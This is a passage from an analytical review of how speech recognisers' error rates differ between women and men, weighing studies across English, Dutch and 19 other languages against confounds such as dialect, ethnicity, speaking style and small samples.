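With four of the five recognisers, a three-to-one imbalance would produce roughly half the gap. Even the impossible extreme would produce the whole gap only with Whisper large-v3. The Meta model is the exception because its plain error rates for Black and white speakers were close, at 4.9 and 4.0 per cent. Its row may understate the role of ethnicity. When Veliche and colleagues analysed the same model with a term for each speaker, Black speakers had about twice the error rate of white speakers. On that measure, a three-to-one imbalance would produce a ratio of about 1.2 between men and women, compared with the 1.39 they found.

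Based on these figures, ethnicity probably accounts for a good part of the Fair-Speech gap, but not all of it.

Herron and colleagues (May 2026) tested Whisper medium and two models from the Wav2Vec family. Across the whole corpus, men did far worse. When they compared only subgroups that matched on every recorded trait except gender, the overall gender difference was no longer significant. Women had a much higher error rate in some matched pairs, and men did in others. They conclude that they can "reasonably rule out" a broad effect of gender and leave it out of the rest of their analysis.

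The test doesn't justify so strong a conclusion, because a comparison of such small subgroups would probably miss a real gap. For a matched pair with four men and four women, and the standard deviation of 15 points that Herron and colleagues consider reasonable for this corpus, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 10.6 points. It therefore has to exceed about 21 points to be significant. If men's true error rate were 4 points higher than women's, only about 7 in 100 such pairs would show a significant difference, and one of those seven would show a higher error rate for women. All seven would exaggerate the size of the true gap at least fivefold.

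The comparison that Herron and colleagues plot includes only pairs whose difference was significant. With small subgroups, this selection would produce large differences in both directions whether the true gap is zero or 4 points. The researchers acknowledge that the variance is high and say that requiring more speakers per subgroup would probably reduce the outliers.

Averaging over all the pairs can also dilute a gap that exists in only some groups. If recognisers did worse on Black men than on Black women but equally well on men and women in every other ethnic group, the other groups would pull the average gap towards zero, and a test of that average could easily miss the difference.

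Comparing women with men among Fair-Speech's 180 Black speakers, and separately among its 413 other speakers, would be more informative than dividing those groups further by age and income. If 135 of the Black speakers were men and 45 were women, the test could reliably detect a gap of about 7 points when speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15, or a little over 3 points when they vary half as much. The corpus is public, so anyone can run this test. Until someone does, the claims that recognisers make twice as many errors on men and that gender makes no difference are both too strong.

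### Men and women of the same ethnicity or dialect

Other studies report results for women and men separately within each ethnic group, and men still have higher error rates. In the 2020 study of racial disparities by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, five commercial systems averaged 41 errors per hundred words for Black men, 30 for Black women, 21 for white men and 17 for white women. Ethnic mix can't explain the 11-point gap between Black men and Black women or the 4-point gap between white men and white women.

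The Black and white speakers in that study came from different collections of interviews, recorded in different places. The gender comparison avoids this problem because the men and women being compared came from the same collection, but it doesn't separate gender from dialect. According to Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers*, the racial disparity was larger among people who used African American Vernacular English more heavily. If the Black men in the sample used it more heavily than the Black women, some of the 11-point gap would be due to dialect.

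Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, come closer to separating gender from dialect. They tested five recognisers on 10,036 stretches of interview speech from 113 men and 110 women in the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL). They studied two features of the dialect, the dropping of a final consonant ("tes" for "test") and the null copula, which is the omission of "is" or "are" ("she happy"). Every regression controlled for gender and age group.

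Men had the higher error rate in every analysis with every recogniser. The estimated gap ranged from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, on material where overall error rates were between 28.5 and 56.4 per cent. The gap was significant for all five recognisers in sentences with both a possible null copula and a final consonant cluster, but for only one in sentences with a possible null copula and no cluster. The analyses use largely the same speakers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

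Everybody in the corpus is African American, so differences in ethnicity can't explain these gaps. The regressions that include the null copula also control for whether the speaker left out the verb, and leaving it out raised the error rate by 10 to 14 points in sentences without a cluster. But Mojarad and Tang did not measure how often each speaker uses dialect features overall, so a man in their data may still speak a stronger dialect than the woman he is compared with. They also did not control for the city or decade of the recordings, although 40 of the men and 28 of the women were recorded in Washington in 1968 and 1969. The recognisers were the smallest English version of Whisper and four older designs, so the estimates are weak evidence about systems built on large language models.

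Harris, Mgbahurike and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Gender and Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, found that the direction of the gender gap changed with the dialect in the podcasts they collected. These were 13 hours of American podcasts in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Chicano English (a variety that arose among Mexican Americans) and Spanglish, which mixes Spanish and English. People with experience of the minority dialects corrected the transcripts. The table shows the error rates, in per cent, of two of the eight recognisers.

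| Dialect | Speakers, both genders | Whisper medium: men | Whisper medium: women | HuBERT large: men | HuBERT large: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American Vernacular English | 10 | 35.3 | 16.6 | 57.5 | 31.8 |
| Chicano English | 9 | 44.7 | 27.5 | 46.6 | 15.9 |
| Spanglish | 9 | 58.0 | 26.0 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Standard American English | 52 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

All eight recognisers make fewer errors on women in the three minority dialects and fewer on men in Standard American English. Whisper medium's overall error rates, 32.8 per cent for men and 21.5 for women, do not show this reversal. A tester who reported only those rates would conclude that the recogniser favours women, which is wrong for Standard American English, the dialect that most of the speakers use.

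The results for each minority dialect come from only nine or ten people, so two or three voices that are hard to transcribe could produce most of a gap between men and women. Harris and colleagues also recorded whether each podcast contained code-switching, meaning that speakers moved between language varieties. It appeared in 87 per cent of the women's podcasts in African American Vernacular English, in all of the women's podcasts in Chicano English and Spanglish, and in none of the men's podcasts in any of the three. If the women were moving towards standard English for part of the time, their recordings contained less of the dialect that recognisers transcribe poorly, which would favour them even in a comparison within one dialect.

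Harris and colleagues reply that the women who did not switch still had far lower error rates than the men, at least in African American Vernacular English, but those women were only 13 per cent of a group of at most ten people. Their better evidence is a sample of 800 recordings from CORAAL, split almost evenly between women and men, on which all eight recognisers had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher for men. On 1,842 recordings of English speeches from the European Parliament, they found no significant difference between women and men.

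The annotators made the podcast transcripts from drafts by the smallest Whisper model, so any error they missed became part of the reference. A Whisper model that repeated the error would then be scored as correct. HuBERT had no such advantage and shows the same reversal, so the drafts are unlikely to have caused it.

Koenecke et al., Mojarad and Tang, and Harris et al. all report more errors on African American men than on African American women, but the three results are not fully independent because all three studies used CORAAL. The only other speakers were ten from podcasts. Fair-Speech is the natural place to look for more.

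### Traits that a corpus does not record

Matching works only for traits that the corpus builder wrote down. Herron and colleagues illustrate this with an invented corpus in which 1 man in 20 and 1 woman in 100 has Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognise. A tester who doesn't know about the disease would attribute its effect to gender. By the dialect formula, with shares four percentage points apart, Parkinson's would have to add 50 points to a speaker's error rate to produce a 2-point gap between men and women. A trait that adds only 10 points would have to be 20 points more common among men. In a small corpus, a difference that large is plausible for strong dialect use or poor phones, but hardly for a rare illness.

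*Sonos Voice Control Bias Assessment Dataset* (Sekkat, Leroy and colleagues, 2024) presents a corpus of music requests made to voice assistants in North American English. Herron and colleagues report that some of the differences by age and gender disappeared once Sekkat and colleagues controlled for the other traits. Ethnicity also had a significant effect on the error rate, but the corpus records it for only a small portion of the speakers, so researchers cannot balance it across the other speakers.

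A researcher can also restrict the test to one kind of speaker. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings* (2026) does this with 951 speakers from the Sonos corpus. For the comparison between women and men, it leaves out children, non-native speakers and everyone whose ethnicity is on record. This removes the known differences without a statistical model, but the result applies only to native-speaking adults. The remaining women and men may still differ in ethnicity, which the corpus doesn't record for them.

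Herron and colleagues propose a check that needs no extra labels. Voices change little in middle age, so a recogniser should do about equally well on two age groups within middle age. If it doesn't, the groups in the corpus probably differ in some other way, and a tester should also distrust the gender gap measured on that corpus.

On Fair-Speech, Ginjala and colleagues found that Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had an error rate of 6.4 per cent for speakers aged 31 to 45 and 2.8 per cent for those aged 46 to 65. This difference of 3.6 points is almost exactly the size of the gap between men and women. Whisper medium did worse on the older group, with an error rate of 11.8 per cent against 8.9, so the direction of the age gap depends on the recogniser. The age effect disappeared when Herron and colleagues used matching, which suggests that uneven recruitment caused at least part of it. However, the subgroups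 were small, so this result is as uncertain as the one for gender.

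## Comparing a result with studies of English and French

A gender gap that remains after matching may still be specific to one corpus or recogniser, so a tester will want to compare it with earlier results. Published comparisons for English go back to the 1980s. The older studies tested recognisers that developers replaced long ago, so their error rates don't predict how a current system will perform. The studies are still useful because they cover several speaking situations, and because people still repeat some of the findings as if they described current products.

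### Broadcasts and telephone calls

In *Do speech recognizers prefer female speakers?* (2005), Adda-Decker and Lamel tested recognition on 20 hours of American English and French. The recordings included prepared speech from broadcasts and spontaneous speech from telephone calls, with three to seven hours of each kind in each language. Women's WER was consistently lower than men's, by between 0.7 and 7 per cent depending on the condition.

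They offered two explanations based on how men and women spoke. In about 4,000 hours of training recordings, women kept more consistently to standard pronunciations than men did. Recognisers of that generation relied on a pronunciation dictionary, so they matched a word like "probably" poorly when a speaker dropped half its sounds. Filled pauses and repetitions also made up a larger share of men's speech.

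Disfluency by itself probably explains little of the gap. *A disfluency study for cleaning spontaneous speech automatic transcripts and improving speech* (Adda-Decker, Habert and colleagues, 2003) examined French radio interviews in which disfluent words made up 8 per cent of the words and 12 per cent of the errors. The recogniser therefore got a disfluent word wrong about 1.5 times as often as the average word. If men said twice as many disfluent words as women, the extra ones would raise men's WER by only about 3 per cent, for example from 20 to 20.6 per cent.

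In *Which words are hard to recognize?* (2010), Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning tested such explanations word by word. They examined the output of two research recognisers from 2004, one built by SRI International and its partners and the other by Cambridge University, on 72 English telephone conversations with 144 speakers and 76,155 words. Both recognisers had separate acoustic models for women and men and adjusted the frequency scale of each recording to offset the length of the speaker's vocal tract. These steps should remove much of the anatomical difference between voices, so any remaining gap is more likely to come from habits of speech.

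Both recognisers still made more errors on men's speech. The comparison covers only complete words, so leaving out an "um" or a broken-off word did not count as an error. The odds in the table are the chance that a word is wrong divided by the chance that it is right.

| Recogniser | Men's errors | Women's errors | Men's odds of an error ÷ women's, plain rates | The same ratio in the joint model |
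|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRI | 19.8% | 16.7% | 1.23 | 1.2 (p = 0.04) |
| Cambridge | 18.1% | 15.3% | 1.22 | Not significant |

The joint model is a logistic regression that predicts whether the recogniser gets a given word wrong:

log (p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b_k x_k + r_speaker + r_word

Here p is the probability of an error. The x terms include the speaker's sex, nearby disfluencies, how long the word lasted, speaking rate, pitch, loudness, and how predictable the word was from the words before it. The r terms allow some speakers and words to be harder to recognise than others for reasons the x terms don't cover. Goldwater and colleagues started with every feature and removed those that did not significantly improve the fit. Sex stayed in the model for the SRI recogniser but was removed from the one for the Cambridge recogniser.

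Goldwater and colleagues conclude that disfluency and word duration account for much of the difference between men and women, but their figures support this less well than they suggest. For the SRI recogniser, adding the other features hardly changed the odds ratio. The p-value changed far more, from below 0.0001 to 0.04, but the two values come from different tests. To test the gap on its own, they shuffled the words at random into two groups 10,000 times and compared the resulting gaps with the real one, which treats the 500 or so words from each speaker as independent observations. The joint model has a speaker term, which widens the uncertainty whether or not disfluency and duration explain anything.

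The two ratios are not strictly comparable. The joint model leaves out contractions, and it estimates the odds for a given speaker and word, which tends to give a larger ratio than comparing group averages. The gap may therefore have shrunk somewhat. A researcher could measure the change by fitting a model with only sex and the speaker and word terms, then adding disfluency and duration to see how far the estimate for sex moves.

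The Cambridge result is not good evidence that the gap disappeared there, either. Individual speakers' error rates under the two recognisers had a correlation of 0.92, so it would be surprising if sex had an effect in one and none in the other. More likely, the effect was similar in both but reached statistical significance in only one.

Duration is a stronger candidate than disfluencies for explaining the gap between men and women. Words just before a broken-off word were wrong about 30 per cent of the time, as were repeated words other than the last in the series, compared with 17 or 18 per cent for all words. But together these were only 2.6 per cent of the complete words. If men had twice as many of them as women, this would account for about a quarter of a point of a three-point gap. Duration, however, affects every word. Short words had many more errors than long ones, and Adda-Decker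 and Lamel had found that men's words were slightly shorter.

The result may also reflect how far speakers' pronunciation strayed from the standard one, which the model did not measure. Goldwater and colleagues suggest that women may be easier to recognise because they tend to keep their vowels further apart, which makes speech easier for people to understand.

### Commands and dictation

*Gender differences in speech recognition performance* (Noyes and Frankish, 1989) reports two early experiments, mainly about how a recogniser should give feedback to its users. Men's and women's recognition rates differed significantly, and the users whom the machine recognised exceptionally poorly were all women. Noyes and Frankish thought that good recognition requires a person to say a word in a consistent way from one occasion to the next, and that gender might influence this consistency. Adda-Decker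 and Lamel measured closeness to the standard pronunciation instead, so both accounts can be right.

A small study of medical dictation is better documented. At the University of Maryland Medical Center, the trainee radiologist Syed Mahmood Ali and colleagues had five men and five women dictate the same ten radiology reports, 2,123 words in all, to a commercial recogniser. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Gender affects speech recognition accuracy rates* (2007), the error rate averaged 8.2 per cent for the men and a "significantly higher" 10.0 per cent for the women. The researchers counted only inserted and deleted words, so a misheard word counted as either no error or two.

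Results varied widely within each gender, from 2.5 to 13.9 per cent for the men and from 1.5 to 20.6 per cent for the women. Without the woman at 20.6 per cent, the remaining four women average 7.4 per cent, which is better than the men's average. Removing the speaker with the worst result from each gender leaves a gap of about 0.6 points.

The gap could have passed a significance test if the test treated each dictated word as an independent observation. By a rough calculation, with 10,615 words for each gender, chance would produce a gap of 1.8 points less than once in 100,000 such tests. There is almost no evidence of a gap if the speakers are the units instead. A range of five values is on average about 2.3 standard deviations wide, so the ranges imply standard deviations of about 5 points for the men and 8 for the women. The gap then has a standard error of 4.3 points, more than twice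 the gap itself, and a 95 per cent interval would run from about 8 points in the women's favour to about 12 in the men's.

A study of ten speakers can detect a very large gap if speakers of the same gender get fairly similar results. Given the spread seen here, the sample-size formula implies that five speakers of each gender would be enough to reliably detect a gap of about 12 points, but that a gap of 1.8 points would require about 220 of each.

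A study of ten speakers can also give reliable results for each speaker, because an error rate measured over 2,123 words is accurate to within about two percentage points. The radiologist with the most errors had about 440 to correct, and the one with the fewest had about 30. Ali warned that such error rates might disproportionately affect female radiologists. The data are stronger evidence that the product was unsuitable for some individuals, including a woman with exceptionally poor results, much like the users Noyes and Frankish singled out.

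### Video captions and the 13 per cent claim

Articles and books often report that Google's speech recognition is 13 per cent more accurate for men. The number comes from a 2016 analysis by Rachael Tatman, then a linguist at the University of Washington, who checked by hand more than 1,500 words of YouTube's automatic captions from 50 videos. According to the Eticas Foundation's *Gender bias in Google's speech recognition*, the captions got 60 per cent of the average man's words right and 47 per cent of the average woman's, a difference of 13 percentage points rather than 13 per cent.

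Larson, in *Research shows gender bias in Google's voice recognition*, a news report for the Daily Dot, quotes two other figures from Tatman. One is a Cohen's d of 0.7, meaning that the difference between the averages was 0.7 standard deviations. The other is that, for a man and a woman picked at random from the sample, there was "an almost 70% chance" that the man's captions would be more accurate. The second follows from the first. If accuracy follows a bell curve with the same spread for both genders, the chance is

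Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.49) = 0.69

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The woman would have the better captions in the other 31 per cent of pairs.

The size of the gap was also uncertain. A difference of 13 points and a d of 0.7 imply a standard deviation of about 19 points. If the videos came from 25 women and 25 men, the 95 per cent interval for the gap runs from about 3 to 23 points, which excludes zero but is wide. Each video also supplied only about 30 words.

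Later writers changed the claim. Caroline Criado Perez's book *Invisible Women*, as quoted in the blog post *You've gone ultrasonic again* (2019), turned the 70 per cent chance into the statement that Google's software was "70% more likely to accurately recognise male speech". An article by Joan Palmiter Bajorek, which BusinessDay reprinted from the *Harvard Business Review*, includes a thought experiment in which a man might get 92 per cent accuracy and a woman 79, again a gap of 13 points. Six years after Tatman's analysis, Lobel (2022) wrote in the present tense in *The Equality Machine* that Google's speech recognition "is 13 percent more accurate for men".

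The table compares what the statements imply. When a writer gives only a relative figure, the calculation starts from Tatman's 47 per cent for women.

| Version | Women's words right | Men's words right | Women's errors ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatman's 2016 analysis | 47% | 60% | 1.3 |
| *Invisible Women*, as the blog post quotes it | 47% | 80% | 2.6 |
| BusinessDay | 79% | 92% | 2.6 |
| Lobel, read literally | 47% | 53% | 1.1 |

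Although the thought experiment keeps the 13-point gap, it doubles the ratio between women's and men's errors, because it moves the gap from a recogniser that got about half the words wrong to one that gets few wrong.

Google responded to Tatman's analysis through Larson, objecting that the sample was small and that the company had no information on how Tatman had chosen the videos or how many speakers there were. It also cited its own research, in which women's WER was 10 per cent lower than men's.

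Liao, Pundak and colleagues (2015) reported that research in *Large Vocabulary Automatic Speech Recognition for Children*. They were building the recogniser for YouTube Kids, and compared genders on about 28,000 recordings from Google's voice search. They note that recognisers are usually thought to do better on men, but they found the opposite. The 10 per cent is presumably relative, since the WER on the whole test set was only about 12.5 per cent, so the gap would be a little over one percentage point.

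The comparison depends on gender labels assigned by three annotators, who listened to each recording and judged whether the voice was a man's, a woman's or a child's. They agreed on 93 per cent of the recordings. Liao and colleagues grouped the disputed ones separately and found that recognition was "surprisingly bad" where annotators disagreed over whether the speaker was a man or a woman. Some of those speakers must have been women, so the women's error rate leaves out their errors. Annotators agreed that the speaker was a woman in 25 per cent of the test recordings, and disagreed over a possible woman in another 6.2 per cent. If all the speakers in that second group were women, an error rate 40 per cent above the men's on those recordings would cancel the women's advantage. The true error rate for women probably lies between the rate that excludes the disputed recordings and the rate that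 counts them all as women's.

Google's reply was also about a different product. A voice search lasts a few seconds and is often spoken into a phone held close to the mouth, while a video may have been recorded on any equipment. The training recordings differed too. For the YouTube Kids recogniser, 1.9 million of the 4.5 million recordings came from speakers whom software had identified as likely children, and training on so many high voices may have improved its recognition of women's speech. Google's result and Tatman's can both be correct.

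The following year, Tatman (2017) published a larger test in *Gender and Dialect Bias in YouTube's Automatic Captions*. It used videos from the "accent tag", an internet craze in which people describe where they come from and read out a list of words. The sample had eight women and eight men from each of California, Georgia, New England, New Zealand and Scotland. This design avoids several common faults because gender and dialect are balanced, everybody reads words from the same list, and each of the 80 speakers has one error rate.

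Women again had the higher WER. The result, t = 3.5 with 78 degrees of freedom, corresponds to a d of about 0.8, close to the 0.7 found in 2016. The samples may overlap, so the two results may not be fully independent. The gap was largest among speakers from New Zealand and New England, and the captions were not reliably more accurate for women in any region. With 16 people in each region, the regional differences are much less certain than the overall gap.

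Tatman points out that the word list was a hard test. Its compilers chose words such as "caramel" and "lawyer" because people pronounce them differently. Each word stood alone, so the recogniser could not use the rest of a sentence to identify it. In ordinary captions, context would correct some of these errors for both women and men.

YouTube captions a video soon after it is uploaded, and the speakers uploaded their videos over five years. The 80 transcripts therefore come from successive recognisers, and Tatman's regression includes a term for the year to adjust for this. It cannot adjust for differences in microphones and rooms, because with one video per speaker, the effect of an unclear voice can't be separated from that of a poor recording.

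To see whether pitch could explain the gap, Tatman recorded one woman reading the list, shifted the pitch of the recording up and down by as much as 60 hertz, and uploaded all seven versions to YouTube. The captions had 9 errors in 434 words, about 2 per cent (the paper prints the rate as .002). Pitch made no significant difference, but with barely more than one error per version, there were few errors for it to affect. It is more informative that the captions were nearly perfect when one woman read slowly and clearly into a headset in a quiet room, because YouTube had often got the same words wrong in the videos. Speaking style, recording quality or improvements in the software can therefore make a large difference.

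Tatman also cites Goldwater and colleagues as evidence that the higher-pitched speech typical of women is harder to recognise. Goldwater and colleagues did find more errors on high-pitched words, but they measured pitch relative to the average for the speaker's sex, so their finding does not compare women's pitch with men's. In their data, women had fewer errors than men.

A follow-up, *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy of Bing Speech* (Tatman and Kasten, 2017), compared YouTube's captions and Microsoft's Bing Speech on four dialects of American English. Neither system's WER differed reliably between women and men. YouTube's error rates did differ significantly by dialect and race, and were lowest for General American speakers and white speakers.

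The follow-up had no speakers from New Zealand, one of the two regions with the largest gaps in the earlier test. YouTube's software may also have changed between the two tests, and a gap may have remained that was too small for the follow-up to detect. The two studies are therefore compatible, but together they don't show that YouTube's captions generally favoured men, or that Google's speech recognition does so now.

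### Speaking situations and the direction of the gap

In each of these studies that looked at individual speakers, people of the same gender differed from each other by more than women and men differed on average. For the two telephone recognisers, the speaker's identity was the most important term in the statistical model. The radiologists' error rates spanned 19 points, about ten times the gap between the genders. Even the 13-point gender gap that Tatman found was smaller than the standard deviation among speakers.

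The direction of the gap varied with the speaking situation.

| Study | Speech | Size of the test | Who had more errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adda-Decker and Lamel | Broadcasts and telephone calls, English and French | 20 hours | Men |
| Goldwater and colleagues | Telephone conversations | 144 speakers | Men |
| Liao and colleagues | Voice searches | About 28,000 recordings | Men |
| Noyes and Frankish | Speech to a machine | Two experiments | Women |
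| Diagnostic Imaging | Dictation of fixed reports | 10 speakers | Women, but within chance |
| Tatman | Isolated words from a list | 80 speakers | Women |
| Tatman and Kasten | Four American dialects, two systems | Not given by gender | Neither, reliably |

Recognisers mostly made more errors on men when speakers chose their own words, and more on women when everybody read the same words. The explanations from the telephone studies would account for this pattern. If men's errors come from rushed words and loose pronunciation, a task that makes everybody speak carefully removes most of the men's disadvantage and makes any difficulty a recogniser has with women's voices easier to see. Later work on interviews also fits, since Koenecke, Nam and colleagues found more errors on men among both Black and white Americans.

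Other studies had different results. Garnerin and colleagues found more errors for women than for men in French radio and television, the same kind of speech in which Adda-Decker and Lamel had found fewer, though the recogniser in the Garnerin study was trained on recordings of far more men than women. In the podcasts that Harris and colleagues collected, there were more errors for women than for men in Standard American English. Liu and colleagues tested several models on unscripted videos and found significant gender differences only "at times".

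The pattern in the table could also come from the recognisers. The two telephone systems had separate models for women and men, which would have protected women from a shortage of female voices in training. YouTube's captions came from commercial software whose design and training data were secret. The tests with fixed text also had few speakers, and researchers with a small sample are more likely to publish a difference than the lack of one.

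A tester could separate the speaking situation from the recogniser by recording the same women and men reading a text and holding a conversation, and running one system on both. The quantity to estimate is the change in the gender gap:

change = (W_talk − W_read) − (M_talk − M_read)

where W and M are the women's and men's speaker-averaged error rates. If women go from 6 per cent when reading to 13 in conversation, and men from 5 to 15, the change is 7 − 10 = −3 points. Women fare worse by one point when reading and better by two in conversation, with the same voices and the same software. Because each speaker appears in both conditions, the test needs fewer people than a comparison of separate groups. The Dutch recordings that Patel and colleagues used come close to this design, since their speakers both read aloud and talked to a machine.

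## Comparing a result with studies of other languages and multilingual systems

Reviews differ on whether speech recognisers usually make more errors on women or on men. Patel and colleagues write that most studies found more errors on women, while *Everyone deserves their voice to be heard* (Raes, Lensink and Pechenizkiy, 2024) reports that most found fewer. Most individual studies cover one language, usually English. An English result may not apply to Dutch, Hindi or Slovak, because recognisers are trained on different recordings for each language.

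### Two recognisers in 19 languages

Attanasio and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3 and SeamlessM4T v2, the newest versions as of February 2024, on 19 languages from eight families. They used read sentences from Common Voice and Fleurs and, for 11 of the languages, parliamentary speeches from VoxPopuli. Average error rates ranged from 12.7 to 19.9 per cent, depending on the model and the corpus.

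The table gives women's error rate minus men's in percentage points, averaged over languages. The standard deviation between languages is in brackets.

| Corpus | Languages averaged | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | 19 | +1.1 (5.3) | +1.1 (3.3) |
| Fleurs | 9 | −1.0 (1.9) | −0.8 (0.7) |
| VoxPopuli | 11 | −0.1 (2.2) | −0.3 (2.2) |

Both recognisers made slightly more errors on women's speech in Common Voice and slightly more on men's in the other two corpora. If each language counts as one observation, only SeamlessM4T's average gender gap on Fleurs is larger than chance would easily explain. Without a real difference, a gap at least that large would occur about 1 time in 100, but it is weaker evidence because it is the most extreme of six averages. The study therefore gives little reason to think that either recogniser favours one gender across languages.

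The gaps in individual languages were much larger, especially in Common Voice, where some languages had wide gaps against women and others against men. Slovak had one of the larger gaps, in favour of men. Italian women and men fared about equally. The two recognisers often had different gaps on the same recordings, except in VoxPopuli, where their gaps were similar for Hungarian, Spanish, French, Dutch, Czech and German.

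Part of this variation must be noise. Suppose speakers' error rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, which Herron and colleagues considered reasonable for Fair-Speech. The gap between the 11 women and 39 men in the Serbian part of Common Voice would then have a standard error of about 5 points, as large as the whole spread between languages in Whisper's results. The Slovak figures, which come from 13 women and 58 men, are nearly as uncertain. For English, with 476 women and 2,262 men, the standard error would be below 1 point. The t-test over resamples that Attanasio and colleagues used does not distinguish the small Serbian and Slovak samples from the large English one.

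The gap also depends on which recordings are used from a corpus. Whisper's average gap on Common Voice was 1.2 points against women in the test set and 0.7 points against men in the training set. Both recognisers had lower error rates on the training set, possibly because their developers trained them on some of it.

The gaps were smaller in VoxPopuli, possibly because its builders' filter had removed many of the difficult recordings on which women and men differ.

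### Speakers who are neither women nor men

For five languages, Attanasio and colleagues also compared men with Common Voice contributors who chose the label "Other". The table gives the relative gap, which is positive when the recogniser made more errors on speakers labelled "Other".

| Language | Speakers labelled "Other" | Whisper | SeamlessM4T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 8 | +4.7% | +52.8% |
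| German | 17 | +37.2% | +17.2% |
| English | 33 | 0.0% | +38.7% |
| Spanish | 42 | −2.0% | +11.4% |
| French | 19 | +5.2% | −0.5% |

Seven of the ten gaps disadvantage these speakers, two slightly favour them and one is zero. Attanasio and colleagues note that the gaps are larger than those between women and men.

Caution is necessary with the largest gap because it comes from eight Catalan recordings. Each resample drew 40 per cent of the smaller group, so the calculation compared about three recordings at a time. If the recordings average ten words and men's error rate is 10 per cent, four extra wrong words across all eight would produce a gap of 50 per cent.

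The English result is more informative because it covers 33 people. SeamlessM4T did far worse on them than on men, while Whisper did equally well on both, so these voices are not hard for every recogniser. But with a standard deviation of 15 points between speakers, a test with 33 people in the smaller group can reliably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more. The results suggest that SeamlessM4T may work less well for people outside the two main categories. This justifies collecting more recordings, but the results can't establish the size of the problem.

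### Pitch, loudness, speaking rate and vocabulary

Attanasio and colleagues then looked for a property of speech that could explain why the gap varies between languages. For each language, they measured how far women and men differed in average pitch, loudness and speaking rate, and correlated these differences with the gap in error rates. They calculated 18 correlations, one for each combination of three features, three corpora and two recognisers.

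Four of the 18 correlations were significant at the 5 per cent level, when chance alone would produce about one. But they are inconsistent. With SeamlessM4T, the correlation for speaking rate was +0.62 on Fleurs and −0.51 on Common Voice. Only one, a correlation of −0.83 between pitch and SeamlessM4T's gap on VoxPopuli, remains significant after a Bonferroni correction. If the pitch difference, like the error gap, is women's minus men's, women fared better in the languages where their voices were higher relative to men's. That is the opposite of what one would expect if recognisers made more errors on high voices.

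They also tried to predict the gap with a regression, and report an average R² of 0.24 and a maximum of 0.42, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictors account for. Three predictors unrelated to the gap would give an average R² of 3/18, or 0.17, for 19 languages and 3/10, or 0.30, for 11, so an average of 0.24 is about what chance would produce.

Another regression, which predicted the error rate of each recording from its acoustic features, had an average R² of only 0.03. This is only weak evidence that the features don't explain the gender gap, because a feature could explain the entire gap and still have an R² close to zero. Suppose that the error rates of individual recordings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and that one feature causes a gender gap of 2 points. Each gender is then 1 point from the overall average, so the gap accounts for 1²/20², or 0.25 per cent,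 of the variation.

Vocabulary gave similar results. Attanasio and colleagues counted parts of speech and names in the reference transcripts and measured the ratio of content words to function words. These measures predicted error rates poorly, with an average R² of 0.09, and differences in them between women and men did not correlate with the gap in error rates. Women and men used different mixes of words even in some corpora of read speech, so a tester can't assume that their texts are equally hard.

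Together these tests make it unlikely that one simple acoustic or lexical difference explains the gaps in all 19 languages, though pitch or speaking rate could still matter in a particular language.

### Reading a speaker's gender from inside Whisper

Attanasio and colleagues found no explanation in the recordings, so they examined the model. They used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal numbers to test whether those numbers contain a given piece of information. For each language in Common Voice, they trained a separate probe to tell women from men at each of 1,000 positions in the output of Whisper's encoder, which cover about the first ten seconds of audio. Probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing.

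The real probes could identify gender fairly easily. They did best in the first milliseconds and worse while the person was speaking. Attanasio and colleagues averaged each language's probe scores over the positions that contained speech, and found a correlation of −0.65 between this average and the gender gap. In languages where the probe scored higher, women's error rate tended to be lower relative to men's.

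With nineteen languages, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.28 to −0.85, so the relationship is probably real in this sample but could be weak or strong. The interval treats the languages as independent, though six are Romance and four are Slavic. For languages with few speakers in the data, the probe score and the gap depend on the same few voices, so one unusual voice can change both.

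A correlation across languages also can't establish a cause. Whisper had far more training data for some languages than for others, which could affect both how its encoder represents voices and how well it recognises women. Attanasio and colleagues could not check this because OpenAI has not released the training data. The probes covered only one recogniser and one corpus.

Attanasio and colleagues suggest that developers might reduce gender gaps by making gender harder to extract from the model. Their result is evidence against this as a general remedy. If the relationship they found were causal, hiding gender would shift the gap against women in every language, narrowing it where men currently fare worse and widening it where women do.

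### Dutch speakers by age and speaking style

Outside English, Dutch has the most detailed evidence. In *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021) trained an older type of recogniser on 483 hours of speech from the Netherlands. They tested it on Jasmin-CGN, a corpus of children, teenagers, people over 65 and non-native speakers reading aloud and talking to a machine. Among native speakers, women and girls had an error rate of 24.4 per cent when reading, compared with 28.1 per cent for men and boys. When they talked to a machine, the rates were 38.4 and 41.7 per cent.

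They write that female speech was recognized better in every group and both speaking styles, but their figures contain two small exceptions. Native girls aged 7 to 11 had a slightly higher error rate than boys when talking to the machine, and non-native women had a slightly higher one than non-native men when reading. The paper contains no significance test.

Feng, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Towards inclusive automatic speech recognition*, added the test, an end-to-end recogniser and a second language, Mandarin. The table gives men's error rate minus women's on the Dutch recordings, in percentage points. A positive number means that the error rate was lower for women, and an asterisk marks a gap that was significant at the 5 per cent level when speakers were the unit of analysis.

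| Speakers | Women, men | Reading, hybrid | Reading, end-to-end | Talking to a machine, hybrid | Talking to a machine, end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native, 7–11 | 35, 36 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −3.0* | −0.4 |
| Native, 12–16 | 31, 32 | 2.5* | 3.2* | 1.5 | 3.7* |
| Native, 65 and over | 45, 23 | 5.1 | 5.3* | 5.1 | 6.5* |
| Non-native, 7–16 | 28, 25 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Non-native, 18–60 | 28, 17 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 5.6 |

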